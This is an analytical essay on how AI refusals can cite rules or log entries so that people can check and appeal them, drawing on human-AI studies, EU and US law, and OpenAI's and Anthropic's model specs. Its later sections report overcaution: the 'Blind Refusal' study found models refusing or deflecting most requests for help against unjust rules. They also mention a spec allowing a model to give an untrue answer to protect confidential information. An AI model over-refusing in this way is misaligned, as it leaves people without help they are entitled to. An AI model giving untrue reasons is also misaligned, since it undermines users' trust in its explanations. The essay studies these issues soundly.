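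The study might have missed a small improvement in accuracy. If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong predictions by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2r − 1) × d, where r is the share of predictions that are right. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so a five-point rise in acceptance would improve accuracy by two points. With 20 predictions per person and 80 people per type of explanation, the researchers would have been unlikely to detect that. But people would gain those two points only by deferring more to a system that is usually right. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may even have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

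Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review in which AI agents find new studies and extract the results, puts the gap at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals overlap, so the larger figure isn't good evidence that the gap has grown. Both averages cover many kinds of AI help, so neither isolates the effect of an explanation or a citation.

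Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The manager probably knows more than the assistant about whether her director approved a ticket, but less about the Data Policy. If the same pattern holds within a single decision, challenging the assistant's facts will help more than challenging its reading of the policy.

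### The case for checkable explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people check the answer. In its clearest example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding a path takes time, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall.

Most explanations show why a program gave an answer without making the answer easier to check. For example, a program that calls a film review positive might highlight the cheerful phrases near the beginning, but the reader still has to read the whole review to discover that the critic ended up hating the film.

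Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't help people check the answer. In 21 of those, people and AI together failed to outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did outperform it, but they also did so without explanations. In all five cases where the explanation did allow checking, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. This evidence is weakened because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, after the results had been published. Later results do fit their argument, however. Kim and colleagues' participants could open the links, while Marusich and colleagues' participants couldn't look up whether a student had passed.

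A verdict can be right even if the reason given for it is wrong. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way through. Likewise, if a manager finds that clause 4.2 doesn't cover her price list, the citation is wrong, but a different clause may forbid the export. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is wrong. Reviewers should look for other relevant clauses before they overturn a refusal.

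Refusals have the advantage of only two possible verdicts. A reviewer who establishes that a refusal is wrong knows that the export should go ahead, while someone who rejects the AI's answer to a law-school question still has to choose among the other options.

Fok and Weld also object to judging people's reliance only by results. If reviewers can't check the 100 refusals and know only that the assistant is usually right, their best policy is to accept them all, including the 20 wrong ones. This is overreliance by the usual definition, but it would be unfair to call the reviewers careless. The company can reduce these errors only by giving reviewers something they can check, because telling them to be more sceptical would mostly lead them to reject correct refusals too.

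For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider checkability more important than faithfulness. This supports the view that an unfaithful citation can still be useful, as long as it is correct and the reader can confirm that.

### Checking a clause and checking a log entry

The manager can read clause 4.2 in seconds, but working out whether it applies may take much longer. Two lawyers might disagree about whether a list of company names and switchboard numbers contains personal data.

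A log entry such as "Ticket lookup at 10:42: no approved ticket" requires almost no judgement, but to check it, the person who was refused must already know about their director's approval or have access to the ticket system.

Which citation helps depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the wrong refusal | What she can learn from the clause | What she can learn from the log entry |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant used a ticket list from before the approval | Nothing, because the clause does require a ticket | That the lookup missed an approval she knows about |
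| The assistant applied the clause to a price list | That the clause covers only personal data | Little, because she really has no ticket |
| A guardrail model classed switchboard numbers as personal data | That the answer depends on what counts as personal data | That a model made this classification, if the entry includes it |
| The ticket system was down | Nothing | That the lookup returned no value, if the entry shows this |

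People may find a cited log entry easier to use than a cited rule when spotting a wrong verdict. In the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment, participants challenged false facts more often than badly weighted ones, but they had the true facts in front of them.

The way the company presents a citation also affects how many people check it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants wouldn't click a link, even though a wrong answer meant losing a chance to get the question right. If the refusal quotes the clause and the lookup result, the manager doesn't have to open anything. She might still need a link to the current ticket record, since the quoted result may be out of date.

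Researchers could measure what each part of a refusal contributes by revealing the parts in stages. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses such a design to separate the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. Reviewers could first judge the request alone, then see the verdict, the cited clause and the log entry in turn, recording a decision at each stage. Including both misapplied clauses and wrong ticket data would show whether each citation helps reviewers catch the mistakes it should expose. Repeated questions might make reviewers more careful than usual, so a separate group should see everything at once.

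A cited log entry can help people spot a wrong refusal if they can check it against other records. A reviewer in the data office, for example, can open the ticket system and find the approval from 10:30. If a manager can't do that and hasn't heard about the approval, the exact time in the log entry may only make the wrong refusal more convincing.

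## Appeals, legal duties and how much to disclose

A reviewer in the data office can correct a wrong refusal only if the manager appeals it. The information the manager needs for the appeal depends on which part of the refusal she disputes.

### Three things to dispute

| What she disputes | Her objection | What she needs from the refusal | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded fact | "My director approved a ticket at 10:30." | The log entry, with the time and source of the ticket data | Anyone who can open the ticket system |
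| The application of the rule | "This file has only company names and switchboard numbers." | The wording of clause 4.2, and which part of the file counted as personal data | A reviewer who knows how the company reads the clause |
| The rule itself | "These customers all agreed to appear on our website, so a ticket is pointless." | The clause number, its purpose and the office that maintains it | The data office |

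A log citation is enough for the first dispute, while the second needs a rule citation and usually a log citation too.

In the third dispute, the manager accepts that she has no ticket and that clause 4.2 covers her file, but she thinks the clause is bad. Neither citation settles that disagreement. The clause number ensures that she and the data office are discussing the same rule, but to argue against it she also needs to know its purpose.

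The three disputes also take different amounts of time to resolve. Someone can check a ticket in a minute, but a committee may need months to change a clause. A company's appeal form could therefore ask the manager which of the three she is raising, and the company could check the facts first if she isn't sure.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that publishing the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A user whose request is refused can complain that the model misapplied the rules if they allow the request, or argue with OpenAI about the rules themselves if they forbid it.

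### What reversal figures can show

The best-known figures on appeals come from the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The European Commission reports that users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms reversed roughly 30%. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in about half the cases they closed.

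Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform in over three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. That total includes default decisions, which it made in the user's favour because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. In those cases, the removal may still have been right.

None of these figures shows that citations help correct errors. The Act requires platforms to give reasons to nearly everyone whose content they restrict, so the totals include no comparison group of people who weren't given reasons. The totals also cover only people who appealed, who presumably had better cases than those who didn't.

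The reversal rate can rise while reviewers correct fewer errors. Suppose an assistant issues 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Bare refusals | Refusals with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 60 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 50 | 30 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 50 | 70 |

In this example, the citation deters people with weak cases, but also 20 people who would have won. The company would see its reversal rate double and might conclude that the citations were helping people decide whether to appeal, which is partly true. To find the 20 people who were wrongly deterred, it would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

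### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring both a rule citation and a log citation. It applies to hosting services, which store what users give them, such as social networks and online marketplaces. A service that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

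- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the service used automated means to find the content or decide on it
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

A user who receives all of this can dispute the facts and the application of the rule. The platform doesn't have to defend the rule itself. The article requires a "ground" but doesn't mention clause numbers, so a platform could cite a broad policy, such as one on hateful conduct, even when a more exact provision exists.

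The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not.

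The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. A company that quoted a plausible criterion its software had never used would presumably fall short. The court's suggestion about different data is similar to what a good refusal to export the customer list would include, which is that the export would have gone ahead with an approved ticket.

But the right covers only decisions that software makes alone, using the person's own data, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

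Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person helps to make. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system, for instance in hiring or credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for the relevant group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 applies only if a system counts as high-risk, it is doubtful whether people can make much use of it before then.

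In the US, the strictest rules on reasons apply to credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing the lender's internal standards or policies is expressly insufficient under Regulation B, so "Our policy doesn't allow this" would be an unlawful explanation for refusing a loan. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is an acceptable reason. It is closer to a logged fact than to a rule, and the lender doesn't have to cite a provision.

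The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the circulars may no longer be in effect. The duty doesn't depend on them, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

None of these laws would normally apply to a chatbot refusal. A chatbot that declines to write malware isn't taking down a user's post, using her personal data to make a significant decision about her, or denying her credit. The laws would matter if a bank rejected loan applications through a chatbot, or if a chatbot company took down something a user had published on its site.

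The sales manager isn't covered either. Clause 4.2 may well exist because of the GDPR, but the people the GDPR protects here are the customers on the list. Any right she has to an explanation would have to come from employment law or her company's own procedures.

### What developers tell their models

Where no law requires an explanation, the reason a chatbot user gets depends largely on what the developer has told the model to disclose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells a model that can't fully answer to "briefly explain why" and then help as far as it safely can. If the user has stated an illicit purpose, a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" is enough. Under the spec, refusals should never be preachy. It accepts "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" but rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because the second could sound judgemental.

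OpenAI wants models to give a brief, general reason for refusing, and other parts of the document discourage anything more exact. It says models should treat non-public policies, system messages and the text of developers' instructions as confidential by default. They shouldn't paraphrase that material closely enough for someone to reconstruct it, or even confirm that confidential instructions exist. The document compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and can answer questions from it but doesn't hand it over.

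This secrecy has limits. The model must not silently apply an instruction that materially changes an answer if doing so would mislead the user, unless the developer has marked the instruction as confidential. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for miles, the model should say it can't use miles and then answer in kilometres. Whenever local law forces a model to leave something out of a response, the model must state what type of information is missing and why. This is the closest the document comes to a rule citation, though the model needn't name the law.

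The document also allows a model to give an untrue answer as a last resort, for instance when nothing else will protect information that someone has explicitly marked confidential. In that rare case, the user can't rely on the stated reason.

These defaults would affect the customer-list case if the company pasted its Data Policy into the developer's instructions. A model following them would probably tell the manager in general terms that it couldn't export the file, without citing clause 4.2. The company could change this by adding one line to the instructions, such as "You may quote clause 4.2". Similarly, in one of OpenAI's examples, the developer lets an assistant tell customers that store staff must approve any refund, but not that it has been instructed to use empathetic language when it turns them down.

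Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, also lets companies impose restrictions without explaining them, as long as a legitimate business reason is plausible. Its example is an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline wanted to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell customers she couldn't discuss the weather. Claude is meant to do the same, so the customer learns that a restriction exists but not the reason for it.

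In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes the constitution's passage on refusals. According to the passage, Claude doesn't have to share its reasons for declining if it thinks withholding them is prudent, but it should be open about not helping. It also shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it's the best it can do.

| | OpenAI (October 2025 version) | Anthropic |
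|---|---|---|
| Giving a reason | Usually a brief one | Optional if Claude thinks silence prudent |
| Hiding that the model is holding back | Generally ruled out where it would mislead | Ruled out |
| Unexplained restrictions from a company | Follow within higher-level rules | Follow if a legitimate business reason is plausible |
| Citing an exact provision | Not required | Not required |

The partial answers that did best in Zheng and colleagues' ratings would fall short of the standards in both documents, because they left out the useful details without indicating that anything was missing.

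The larger difference between the two companies is how they want their models to make decisions. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It acknowledges that clear rules "offer more up-front transparency and predictability" and make violations easier to identify. But it argues that rules often don't cover the situations that arise, and that following them rigidly can lead to poor outcomes. OpenAI also leaves room for judgement, but it organises its document as instructions with ranked levels of authority.

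When Claude refuses a request after weighing several considerations, there may be no single clause that required the refusal. Citing one would then misrepresent how Claude decided. Naming the consideration that weighed most would be more accurate. The user could dispute that judgement, but she would have no fixed text to check it against.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave accordingly.

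### The case for disclosing less

People who know exactly what a system checks can find ways round it, but this matters more for some rules than others. Clause 4.2 requires an approval that exists only in the ticket system, so reading the clause doesn't help anyone get one. Other rules protect much less once people know them, and for those the system could give the user a category and show the exact reason only to a reviewer. OpenAI gives a stronger reason for secrecy in a few areas: a detailed policy on dangerous information can itself contain dangerous information.

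A second objection is that log entries may expose other people, such as the colleague whose suspended ticket was under investigation. Leaving out his name protects him, but the manager then can't check whether the suspension should block her export. The EU court addressed a similar problem in C-203/22. It ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An employer could give the same role to a reviewer outside the manager's department.

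Operators also have reasons to keep their instructions confidential, since these may contain commercial details, and the airline's point about the weather is fair. But an operator can keep the full document confidential and still disclose some of its rules, as the refund example shows. The argument for secrecy is even weaker for a workplace rule like clause 4.2, because a company that can discipline the manager for breaking the rule has little reason to object to her reading it.

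The last objection is that long reasons can sound like lectures, but a citation can be short. The wording of clause 4.2 and the result of the ticket lookup total fewer than 20 words and contain no judgement of the manager. A refusal sounds like a lecture when the model adds sentences about the importance of privacy, which she can't check and doesn't need.

These objections can be answered without printing the whole record. A reasonable minimum is what the person needs to decide whether to appeal: the provision, the fact that triggered it, and where to send an objection. This should be in the message itself because few people open links. The reviewer should be able to see everything else.

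Fairness is another reason to explain refusals, whether or not the explanations help correct errors. OpenAI writes that it publishes its rules partly because people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. It acknowledges that the public document leaves out some internal policy distinctions. A user whose request falls under an unpublished distinction can't look up the rule that decided her case, so the fairness argument supports telling her about it in the refusal.

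### When the rule itself is bad

A citation can be correct and faithful even when the rule it names is absurd. Suppose clause 4.2 requires a ticket approved by an office that the company closed last year. The manager has no ticket, the clause covers her file and the assistant applied it. She would therefore lose a dispute about the facts or the application, even though nobody can approve a ticket any more.

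Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how language models respond when someone wants help getting round a rule like this. They used 1,290 invented requests, including a control group in which the rule was fair and properly applied. In the other requests, the rule had one of four defects:

- the authority behind it was illegitimate
- its content was unjust or absurd
- someone was applying it unfairly
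- the user had a good reason for an exception.

The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords and employers. These were all third parties, so the models weren't enforcing a policy of their own. The test also didn't involve rule citations.

Across 18 configurations, models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests involving a bad rule and 4.2% of the control requests. They refused or deflected the other 75.4% of the bad-rule requests. Even excluding requests that called for independently dangerous knowledge, models failed to help in 59.6% of cases, so danger doesn't explain all of the refusals and deflections.

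In 57.5% of the responses about bad rules, the model discussed whether the user's circumstances undermined the rule. That includes responses that considered the user's objection and rejected it. The figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 classified the responses, and two people who checked a sample of 200 found such discussion less often than it did.

The published percentages imply that models helped in about 26% of the cases where they discussed the objection and 23% of those where they didn't. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to reason about a rule is decoupled from their decision to refuse. The small gap supports this conclusion, although it doesn't show how often the models thought the objection was sound.

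Making models more willing to help wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the bad-rule requests, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped people get around a third of the fair rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the bad-rule requests. No model combined a high rate of help against bad rules with a low rate against fair ones.

The study also uses "refuse" broadly. The researchers had users ask for help breaking the rule rather than help with a complaint, so a response that sent the user to an appeal procedure counted as a failure to help. That seems right for a journalist who faces an authoritarian censor and has no fair procedure to use. It is less clearly right for an employee who faces a silly rule and can reach a data office.

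The test also gave the models only the user's side. The researchers had screened the cases so that the injustice was obvious from the user's account, but an assistant in real use can't assume that the account is complete. The manager might believe that the approving office has closed when it has only changed its name. An assistant that exported the list on her word would ignore a rule that protects customers who have no say in the conversation.

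The best response to the manager is probably to keep the block and help her challenge the rule. The assistant could cite clause 4.2, tell her it can't find the office the clause names, and offer to draft a request for an exception to whoever now maintains the Data Policy. If nobody has the power to grant one, she has no way to get the file, however accurate the citation is.
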